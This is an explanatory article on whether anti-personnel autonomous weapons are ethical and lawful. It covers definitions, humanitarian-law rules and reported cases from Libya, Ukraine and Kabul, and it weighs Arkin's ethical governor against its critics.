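# Would autonomous weapons that target people make the world better? The ethical case against lethal autonomy and the case for it

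## What is an autonomous weapon that targets people, and what is the dispute about?

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, both define it in nearly those words. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly aimed at missiles, radars and ships. Governments disagree about whether anyone should have anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which attack people. In September 2026, Russia told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a meeting of the states in a treaty on conventional weapons, that it saw big advantages in lethal autonomous weapons and no convincing argument for new prohibitions. Austria wanted a binding protocol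 "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable".

The ethical argument is about twenty years old. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point to a 2005 paper from the US Naval War College and a handful of articles from 2007 and 2008, including "Killer Robots," in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who could be held responsible for a war crime committed by a machine. In the same years, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubted that a robot could tell a soldier from a civilian. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) sums up the military case with a 2005 remark by Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a 2009 book that machines programmed with the laws of war might behave better than soldiers do. That same year,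 Sharkey, Sparrow, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to press for limits. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, and in April 2013 it and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which took the debate beyond academic journals to governments.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a commander faces enemy infantry in a belt of trees beside a farm, and she has a small armed drone that can find and attack targets without a pilot. She activates it and sets the area (the trees and the field next to them), the time (thirty minutes) and a target profile, which is the sensor pattern that makes the weapon treat something as a target. The profile might be a warm, human-sized shape carrying a long object. The drone flies over the area, taking readings with its cameras and heat sensors. Software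 compares each reading with the profile, and when one fits closely enough, the drone dives and explodes. Other weapons of this kind measure weight, sound, speed or radio signals.

No one has looked at the man under the drone and decided that he should die. The commander knew what kind of thing the drone would hit, but not whom, exactly where, or when in the thirty minutes. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats this ignorance as the source of most of the legal problems. A weapon can work in the same four steps without artificial intelligence, using only a very simple sensor.

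Target selection is partly human even in a fully autonomous attack, because people choose the category of target and the machine then finds a target that fits it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares the drone's part with the way NATO forces select targets. There, political leaders, intelligence staff and lawyers narrow a pool of candidates over many stages, and somebody makes a last check before firing. An autonomous weapon takes over only the end of this process.

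In September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN body that drafts possible rules, had to settle where autonomy begins. According to a UN transcript, its chair explained that a weapon falls outside the group's description if the people planning the attack have picked out the particular formation it is sent against. It falls inside if they have named only a class of targets and the system determines which members of that class to attack. A drone sent against a squad that planners picked out beside a particular tree would therefore fall outside the description, while one sent against anyone armed among the trees would fall inside it.

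### Neighbouring weapons, and the human in the loop

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, though it may look identical to one from the ground. It may steer itself between waypoints, but its operator watches a video feed, picks the person and fires. A homing missile that a pilot has locked onto one tank also steers itself toward a target somebody chose, and US policy classes such weapons as semi-autonomous. Other homing missiles do qualify as autonomous. Lundgren and Wood include the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on enemy radar signals, among the old weapons that meet the usual definition.

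Landmines also meet this definition. A mine's sensor is a pressure plate or a tripwire, its target profile is roughly anything heavy enough to set it off, and it waits for its victim instead of searching. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. They matter to the argument because many states have already banned anti-personnel mines in a 1997 treaty.

Decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons, because they suggest targets to people, who then decide whether to attack. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data and passes its suggestions to analysts. Sari notes that at least one human decision separates the software's output from any use of force. That decision may be a weak safeguard, however. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough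 checking, among the most common objections to these systems.

People in this debate often sort weapons by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until a person acts. With a human "on the loop", it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation. The last two categories are hard to separate, as *Warfare* shows with the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a zone. The commander who switched the gun on can also switch it off, but *Warfare* does not count this as being on the loop, since the gun still selects and engages targets by itself. The US definition of an autonomous weapon likewise covers weapons that an operator can override. An off switch is useful only if there is time to use it, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, shoots down incoming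 missiles so quickly that a supervisor can hardly keep up.

### Why the definitions differ

The philosophers Lundgren and Wood sort the rival definitions into two families. The standard definition, which this section began with, is very broad. It covers missile interceptors, landmines and, read literally, combat dogs and a propaganda chatbot that picks its own audience. Definitions in the other family require something closer to a mind. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any, a politically useful claim that it could not have made under a broader definition.

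A definition can also settle the ethical question in advance. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also be able to change its own rules of operation. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could test such a weapon properly before use, so it would already be illegal and there would be nothing left to debate. Their reply is stronger against weapons that rewrite their own rules than against those that only change internal states, because any guidance computer does the latter.

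They propose starting from a base definition and adding terms to suit the purpose, instead of looking for a single definition. The base is roughly a machine that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The added terms specify how autonomous the machine is, in which functions, whether it is designed to kill, and whether it is used against people or objects. A treaty and a test manual need different additions. This approach makes it easier to see what two people disagree about, though it cannot make governments agree on which additions belong in a treaty. The Group of Governmental Experts' text of September 2026 instead covers any system that can select and attack a target by itself, if the attack can kill, whatever its designers intended. Lundgren and Wood find that too broad as well, because falling debris from an intercepted missile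 can kill someone.

The addition that matters most here is the class of target, and the reasons for it lie in the law.

### The rules of war, applied to the drone among the trees

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, whoever started it. Its rule of distinction allows attackers to target only fighters and military objects, not civilians. They may not attack a farmer carrying a length of pipe across a field, even if he looks like a rifleman on a heat camera. He loses that protection if he joins the fighting, but only while he takes part. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He is a lawful target during the theft if he steals to help the enemy, but not if he steals for his own gain, though the two thefts could look the same on any sensor.

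The law also protects anyone *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), meaning soldiers who have surrendered, are captives, or are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. One man among the trees bends to lay down his rifle. In sensor data, his movement can resemble that of a man about to raise one. Countries also have no agreed signal for surrender, since France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to talk.

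Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a family is sheltering in the farmhouse and a single sentry is leaning against its wall. Killing him with an explosive may also kill five civilians, for very little military gain. Ten minutes earlier, when a mortar crew stood there, the same attack might have been proportionate. Finally, the rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

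A soldier with a rifle can apply all this to the man in front of him, but the drone's commander has to apply it ahead of time, to people she has not seen. In the ICRC's view, when she activates the drone she must be satisfied that any strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any moment of the thirty minutes, would be lawful. That is feasible only under tight limits, and the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such a weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. Sari argues instead that the duty to verify applies to the actual person under attack, so nobody can fully meet it, or judge proportionality, before the weapon has found that person. If he is right, some of the checking must happen while the drone is in the air, and if the drone has no link to a human, only its software can do it. The ICRC, however, holds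 that humans may not hand legal judgements to a machine at all.

Targeting missiles and tanks raises far fewer of these problems. A tank is a military object by nature and remains one, whereas a soldier who collapses can become a protected person within a second. Machines also recognise vehicles more reliably than they recognise fighters. For these reasons, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules. One would limit the objects that autonomous weapons may target to those that are military by nature, and the other would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase taken from the law on landmines. The ICRC adds that such weapons could spread to police forces and armed groups.

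Whether an autonomous weapon targets people or objects depends on what it responds to, not on who dies. An autonomous missile that destroys a tank will probably kill the crew, but it still counts as a weapon against objects. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a soldier on a motorcycle, who has the profile of both a vehicle and a person.

### Two questions and a choice of comparison

Most of the legal worries above are predictions that the weapons will make mistakes. If a machine someday recognised surrender better than frightened young soldiers do, those worries would become reasons to use it. Other objections would remain, so it helps to keep two questions separate.

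The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether anti-personnel autonomous weapons lead to better or worse outcomes, including civilian deaths, soldiers' deaths, the number of wars and what happens when a dictator or criminal gang gets the weapons. Evidence can in principle answer this question. The second is whether using them is wrong whatever the outcome, for instance because it is degrading for a person to be killed by a machine that cannot grasp what death is. Casualty counts cannot refute such a claim. Philosophers call arguments about the first question consequentialist and arguments about the second deontological. Someone who accepts a deontological principle need not think it absolute. She may believe that such killing is a serious wrong and still allow it if enough lives were at stake.

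Some objections belong to both kinds. An example is the responsibility gap, which arises when no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death. Critics may think this is in itself an injustice to the dead. They may also fear, as *Warfare* notes, that armies nobody can punish will behave worse, a prediction that evidence could disprove. Answering one of these objections does not answer the other.

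Whether an autonomous weapon improves outcomes depends on what would have happened without it. If the alternative to the drone among the trees is an artillery barrage on the same position, even a mediocre target profile might do better, because shelling cannot spare the farmer or the man laying down his rifle. If the alternative is a piloted drone, whose operator can see the raised hands and turn away, the autonomous one may well do worse. Infantry could take prisoners, but they would risk their own lives and act under fear and anger. If the commander would otherwise have left the position alone, nobody killed in the attack would have died there without the drone.

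A fair comparison is between using the weapon and what she would have done without it. That alternative varies from case to case, and having the weapon can change it. If enemy jamming has cut the link to her piloted drones, she can't use them, and her options may be the autonomous drone, the guns or waiting. Over a whole war, the number of attacks matters as much as the harm in each. In a hypothetical war, a hundred attacks that each kill two civilians kill two hundred in total. If a weapon halves the deaths per attack but is so cheap and safe to use that commanders attack three times as often, the total rises to three hundred.

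## Have such weapons already killed people, and what does their record show?

Yes, because landmines meet the standard definition of such weapons, and armies have laid them for well over a century. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly count by campaigners against the weapon, still records several thousand people, most of them civilians, killed or injured each year by mines and other leftover explosives. There is little evidence about newer weapons, which search for a person and recognise one by camera or heat sensor. One Ukrainian manufacturer says his drones killed soldiers this way in 2024, but nobody has confirmed it. The best-documented deaths, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, were caused by a drone apparently built to find propane tanks rather than people.

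### Sentry guns and loitering munitions

South Korea has placed sentry guns near its border with the North, and Israel has done so along the Gaza fence. These guns detect a person entering a zone, track the person and aim. Some can be set to fire by themselves. DoDAAM, the South Korean maker of the Super aEgis II, told the BBC in 2015 that the gun's original version could fire automatically. Customers asked for safeguards, so an operator now has to enter a password before the gun will shoot. Soldiers in control rooms have reportedly used Israel's guns to kill people in Gaza. Nobody has publicly documented a death from a sentry gun that fired by itself.

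A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles until it has a target, and then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, waits for an enemy radar to switch on and attacks the source of the signal, so it is an autonomous weapon aimed at objects. Its successor, the Harop, also has a camera that lets an operator steer it. During fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, an Azerbaijani Harop reportedly struck a bus and killed seven Armenians. A bus gives off no radar signal, so a person almost certainly picked that target.

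Most weapons that can attack on their own can also attack under human control, and outsiders often can't tell from the wreckage which happened. The same uncertainty applies to air defences, such as the American Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most quoted case rests on one passage in a March 2021 report by the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there. In 2020, troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating from Tripoli under attack by the Turkish-backed government. The panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an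 operator. In May 2021, newspapers around the world reported this as perhaps the first time a robot had hunted people down by itself.

The passage establishes much less. The panel attributed the strikes to piloted drones or autonomous munitions, so any particular strike could have come from either. It gave no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 attack, and it did not say that one had killed anybody. Its remark about programming describes what the munition could do without a data link to an operator, but a weapon with that ability can still be flown by hand. STM's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though he had an obvious interest in saying so, and his company had marketed the Kargu as an autonomous attack drone. The evidence supports only the conclusion that a weapon advertised as able to attack by itself was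 in Libya in 2020, and it does not show how anyone used it there.

### What happens when the radio link drops

Most of the "AI drones" in news reports from Ukraine do something more limited than search for victims. The usual attack drone is a small quadcopter with a camera and a warhead, and its pilot flies it by live video over a radio link. That link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, because jammers sit close to the people they protect and because trees and hills block the signal as the drone descends. Both armies have therefore added terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the final stretch. An attack goes roughly like this:

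1. The pilot flies to the area, sees a truck or a soldier on the screen and decides to attack.
2. The pilot puts a box around the target and locks on. The software stores the image inside the box as a pattern.
3. In every new camera frame, the software finds the patch that best matches the pattern, updates the pattern as the target turns and grows larger, and steers to keep it in the centre of the view.
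4. The link drops. The drone needs no further instructions, and it keeps correcting its course until it hits.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to reach a target it locked onto from 500 metres away. In that time a soldier can throw down his rifle or a child can run out of a doorway, and the pilot can no longer call off the strike. If smoke briefly hides a truck, the tracker can also switch to a car beside it. Still, a person looked at the particular target and judged it only seconds before the strike, which is why US policy would class such a drone as semi-autonomous.

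A drone that searches an area compares everything it sees with a target profile, so each passer-by is another chance for a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search drone recognises every soldier but mistakes one civilian in fifty for a soldier. In an area with four soldiers and two hundred civilians, eight people will fit the profile, and four of them will be civilians. The same error rate would endanger almost no civilians over a trench line that is empty of them. With terminal guidance, the number of bystanders matters less, because the software only has to track a target that a person has already selected.

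Autonomy in the war in Ukraine is most commonly used for terminal guidance, which steers a weapon to its target in the last stage of flight. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news site's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the armies have used machine vision at scale only after an operator has chosen the target. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), an article by the researcher Gerald Mako, reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That is hard to reconcile with the widespread use of target locks. Perhaps the prohibition applies to choosing the target, and Mako oversimplified it.

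The two kinds of drone can share a camera, computer and airframe, so an inspector who examined only the hardware could easily mistake one for the other. Mako points out that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after an army buys it, while the rules for buying and reviewing weapons are designed for weapons that don't change. Both sides also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre to carry the video and the pilot's commands.

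### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The clearest claim that drones have searched for people and killed them comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company. In June 2026, he told *New Scientist* about a test in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town in eastern Ukraine. According to *Small Wars Journal*, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked with no human involved in the final decision. If this is true, it is the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons, other than mines, against people in combat. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially says it fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement.

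AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the ten drones had no video feed or any other link to their operators, so nobody watched the attack. The drones reportedly killed a couple of Russian soldiers and also attacked a tank, but without footage, attributing the deaths to them is an inference. Kokhanovskyy may well be right, but artillery and piloted drones also kill people on that front every day and could have killed the soldiers instead. Even if he is right, nobody can say whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender when the drones found them, or what the remaining drones hit.

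His description of the target profile is alarming: "Everything it sees will be killed." If he meant this literally, the drones barely distinguished between people, and any distinction came from the choice of area. A resident who had stayed behind would have been in as much danger as a Russian infantryman, just as in a minefield. AvBrief also reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial.

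Ukraine has continued to test other systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that its forces were trying out drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. As of late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from attacks by these drones.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. The Insider and Meduza both drew on the same New York Times investigation,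 so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to this station and that its software, trained on images of propane tanks, was to pick out a target on the final approach. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and blew up short of the tanks.

The physical evidence is much better than for Chasiv Yar. According to Meduza, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands, so nobody could have been steering them by radio. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were genuine. Resellers supply them widely, which could make it easier for armed groups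 to build something similar.

However, a drone with a small computer and no antenna could be following stored pictures of the terrain to a fixed point rather than choosing its own targets. Investigators did find such pictures in the module. The claim about target selection depends on the recognition code, which the Russians had left unencrypted. Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side in the war, read that code. The reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not include the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The account is probably right in outline, but an independent examination of the code would make it much stronger.

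Even if the investigators' account is right, the case is little evidence of whether machines can tell civilians from soldiers. Human operators had already decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. The software was looking for tanks of gas, and the three people died because the drone flew badly. Had it worked perfectly, it would have set off a propane tank there, perhaps killing more people. The weapon may not even fit the description the Group of Governmental Experts discussed in September 2026, because its operators had picked the station and left only the choice of tank to the machine. But according to the investigators, an army has sent experimental weapons that select targets into a city where civilians were buying fuel. Ukraine says Russia had been testing them there since May.

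### Sudan and the Middle East

News reports often cite Sudan and the Middle East, along with Ukraine, as proof that killer robots are already in use. A typical example is the Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, which mentions that armies have used "AI-assisted weapons" in all three places but names no incident, weapon or victim. The term "AI-assisted" could cover a drone with terminal guidance or a program that suggests targets to an officer.

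The better-known examples in the Middle East are systems that help select targets for a human to approve. Israel's Lavender system marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, and officers approved the targets. Small Wars Journal reports that in the war with Iran, American software may help detect, identify and rank targets, while a human makes the final decision to engage. Israel also used an AI-guided drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021, but public accounts do not establish whether any of those drones attacked a person without a soldier's approval. A news agency's passing mention of Sudan is not enough to show that a machine there has chosen and killed a person, but the possibility can't be ruled out, because few investigators can reach the places where drones strike.

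### What the casualty figures count

Drones of every kind are killing many more civilians in Ukraine than they did at the start of the war. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which verifies casualties individually, attributed at least 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries to short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports that the mission counted 89 civilians killed and 588 injured near the front line in June 2026 alone, the highest monthly figures there since the invasion began, and that short-range drones caused most of these casualties. It is unclear from the wording whether the two figures cover drones alone or all weapons near the front. If drones caused even half of those 89 deaths, they killed more than a tenth as many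 civilians in that one month as in the first 38 months of the war.

*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that weapons of all kinds killed 372 civilians and injured 1,981 across Ukraine in October 2026, nearly double the toll a year earlier. The total since February 2022 had reached almost 18,000 killed and almost 58,000 injured, according to the UN dispatch in Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026). Long-range missiles and drones striking cities account for much of the recent increase.

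Such numbers describe drone warfare as a whole, though people who campaign against autonomous weapons sometimes cite them. Most short-range drones have a pilot who watches the target on a screen, and where software takes over at the end, a person has normally chosen the target first. The UN figures do not count the few exceptions separately, if they include any.

In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone units had deliberately killed civilians along the Dnipro river in Kherson province, and that the pilots could see whom they were attacking. Residents near the front told monitors that they felt hunted while shopping for food, cycling or walking their dogs. A human at the controls therefore does not guarantee restraint, but autonomy would not necessarily protect civilians either. A commander who wants to kill civilians could give an autonomous drone a target profile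 that fits them, even if its software could distinguish perfectly between soldiers and civilians.

### The comparison that nobody can yet make

No public dataset compares civilian deaths per attack with and without autonomy. To build one, a researcher would need to know the time, place and weapon used in each attack, and whether a pilot steered to the end, software finished an attack on a target a pilot had chosen, or software found the target itself. The researcher would also need to know who was hit, who else was nearby and what the attackers believed beforehand. The dataset would have to include attacks that pilots called off, for example after seeing that a supposed gunman was a farmer carrying a pipe. Critics expect machines to lack this kind of restraint, but it leaves no casualties to count.

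Even then, simple averages would mislead her. An army's autonomous drones will seem very safe if it sends them only over trench lines that civilians left two years ago, and terrible if it sends them into cities where jamming is heaviest. She would have to compare attacks in similar places, on similar targets and with similar numbers of civilians nearby. For the drone among the trees, she would also need to know what the commander would have used instead.

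A handful of tests would reveal little about how often such weapons harm civilians. Suppose someone proved that none of the ten drones near Chasiv Yar harmed a civilian. A weapon that harms civilians in one attack out of four would still have about a 6 per cent chance of harming none in ten independent attacks. A hundred attacks without civilian harm would rule out rates much above 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but only for conditions like those of the test.

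The armies hold most of the data needed to assess these weapons' record. Ukrainian drone units submit videos of their strikes to earn points toward new equipment. By late 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered about two million hours of footage from more than 15,000 drone crews, its founder told Reuters. The Russian military has its own recordings, and manufacturers know which software version each drone carried and how it performed in trials. UN monitors, hospitals and prosecutors have the evidence of who the victims were. Matching that evidence to the strike data by place and minute would allow at least a rough comparison between piloted attacks and attacks that software completed. Neither army has much reason to allow this during the war, since the files would expose tactics and could serve as evidence of crimes.

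Drones that search for targets by themselves may leave little record of what they did. A drone without a data link sends back no video and then destroys itself, so there may be no footage or operator's log to examine. Small Wars Journal warns that this would make violations harder to verify and easier to deny. To know what its drones had done, an army would have to fit them with recorders that survive the explosion or send a second drone to film the attack.

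## Could machines spare civilians better than soldiers do?

Machines might spare civilians better than soldiers do in some places, but nobody has yet shown this for weapons that attack people. Neither army in Ukraine has released the records needed to compare the two, so people who expect machines to do better point mainly to how badly soldiers behave, and doubters to what software fails to recognise.

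### Six reasons for optimism

The roboticist Arkin makes the best-known optimistic argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He expects robots to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though not to be perfect, and he gives six reasons.

Arkin's strongest reason is that a robot has no life to protect. When a man at a checkpoint reaches into his coat, a soldier who waits to see what comes out may die, so he may shoot too early. An army can let a robot wait, move closer or take the first bullet. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, including radar that can see through walls, and to combine reports from many sources faster. Robots feel no fear or anger, and they need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency under stress to bend new information to fit what one already believes. Arkin's example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*,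 which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers showed the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. Robots working beside soldiers could also record and report abuses, which might discourage soldiers from committing them.

A robot *could* be more careful for these reasons, but only if somebody builds it that way. A ground robot can wait in a doorway all afternoon, but a small attack drone may have only minutes of battery left. If it can't return, its operators lose it whether or not it finds a target, so they have some reason to make it less selective about targets. The Ukrainian manufacturer who said his drones would kill everything they saw was describing an indiscriminate weapon. Recording abuses doesn't require an armed robot either, since a helmet camera can do it.

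### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

Arkin's main evidence about how human soldiers behave is *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a survey of American troops in Iraq by the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General. About 10 per cent of the soldiers and Marines admitted mistreating noncombatants. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Angry troops were about twice as likely to have mistreated someone, which fits Arkin's view that emotion causes much of the abuse.

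*Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) defines "mistreating" noncombatants as stealing from them, damaging their property needlessly, or hitting or kicking them. The army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who held hostile attitudes had not acted on them. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted mistreating noncombatants. The true share was probably higher, since people tend to under-report their misconduct even in anonymous surveys.

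The survey is good evidence that ordinary, trained soldiers often fall short, but poor evidence about wrongful killing, because the 10 per cent figure covers theft, broken property and kicks. It also can't show how many civilian deaths come from rage and how many from honest mistakes, and a machine without emotions would prevent only the deaths that come from rage. The survey didn't cover machines, so it can't show whether they would spare civilians better than soldiers do.

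Soldiers' conduct can also improve. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied an American brigade whose officers led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about film clips, including a village search from *Platoon*. The share of surveyed soldiers who admitted needlessly damaging private property fell from 13.6 per cent before the training to 5.0 per cent three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group, so less intense fighting, or soldiers learning which answers their officers wanted, could explain some of the change. But if the training caused even half of it, Arkin's robots would have to outperform soldiers who behave better than those of 2006, and training would be a much cheaper first step than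 robots for an army that wanted to protect civilians.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's plan for the machine is a piece of software he calls an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it can let the attack through or suppress it. In simplified form, the weapon may fire only if it passes every one of these checks:

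1. **Authority.** People have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need for the attack.
2. **Certainty.** The recognition software classifies the target as a combatant with a certainty above a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot can move to get a better view.
3. **Prohibitions.** No prohibition applies. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, an army's own orders about when its troops may fire. They include attacking a hospital and firing outside the assigned area. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a noncombatant and alerts friendly troops to take him prisoner.
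4. **Obligation.** At least one rule requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If the law allows the shot but no order requires it, the weapon holds fire.
5. **Proportionality.** The software tries each available weapon and release point, looking for the combination that would destroy the target with the least other harm. If even that harm is too great for a target of this importance, the weapon holds fire.

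The same rule in symbols is:

fire only if A and (c ≥ t) and not (F₁ or F₂ or … Fₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … Oₘ) and (h ≤ H)

Here A is authority, c is certainty and t is the threshold for certainty. Each F is a prohibition and each O is an obligation. h is the least harm the software can find, and H is the most harm that people have decided to accept for such a target. A single prohibition is enough to stop an attack, and so is certainty below the threshold.

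Arkin's group built a prototype of the governor and ran it in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was classed as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The researchers had invented the harm limits and weapon statistics for the demonstration.

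Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objects that the governor cannot tell a combatant from a civilian. It relies on other software to do that, so if the second check receives a wrong label, the weapon will kill the wrong person even if all the later checks work flawlessly. He also separates an easy proportionality problem, choosing a munition that kills fifty schoolchildren instead of two hundred, from a hard one, deciding whether to attack near the school at all. Arkin's fifth check solves the easy problem, then looks up the answer to the hard one in a table that people filled in before they knew about the taxi.

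The governor works best where the rules need little interpretation. In *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, the philosopher Don Howard gives the example of the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in October 2015. He argues that a drone with the hospital's coordinates on its list of prohibited targets would not have fired on it autonomously. This is plausible because comparing a position with a list requires no judgement about people. But engineers could add the same veto to an aircraft with a human crew, and then both the crew and the software would have to fail for the aircraft to bomb a hospital. The governor is therefore a better argument for software that blocks attacks than for software that starts them. Howard also concedes that another army could program its robots to fire in uncertain cases.

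### Ten deaths in Kabul

A fair comparison needs a human baseline, and one case shows that even patient, well-equipped people can kill civilians by mistake. On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Department of Defense's *DoD: August 29 Strike in Kabul 'Tragic Mistake'* reports that as many as six Reaper drones had been watching a compound that intelligence linked to an Islamic State group. Observers followed the car from there for about eight hours.

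The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, the observers mistook the water cans he loaded for explosives. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody watching noticed. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the strike, blamed errors of execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. He told Janes that the intelligence was probably sound but had been wrongly linked to that house and car. He also thought stress had contributed to the bias, because a bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport three days earlier (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

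This is scenario fulfilment much as Arkin describes it. The crew flying the drone were in no danger from the car, so taking people off the battlefield doesn't prevent it. A program that only counted the people in each frame might well have spotted the child and prompted someone to stop the launch. It is much less clear that software would have understood the water cans. The cameras recorded the day's events correctly, but the observers misread them. An autonomous weapon sent after a white car that had stopped at that compound would probably have hit the same car, and nobody would have been watching who might have called off the strike.

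A single disastrous strike also can't show how often strikes go wrong. The Kabul strike was "very unique", according to Said, who repeatedly warned against generalising from it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that his own account raises doubts about the whole American drone programme. Settling the disagreement would again require records of the attacks that crews called off.

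### Hitting the right spot and the wrong person

The missile in Kabul hit the car it was aimed at, and the military had set it to explode inside the vehicle to limit the harm. Advocates of autonomous weapons often promise this kind of precision, but identifying the people at the target is harder than hitting it, and a precise weapon can still kill an aid worker.

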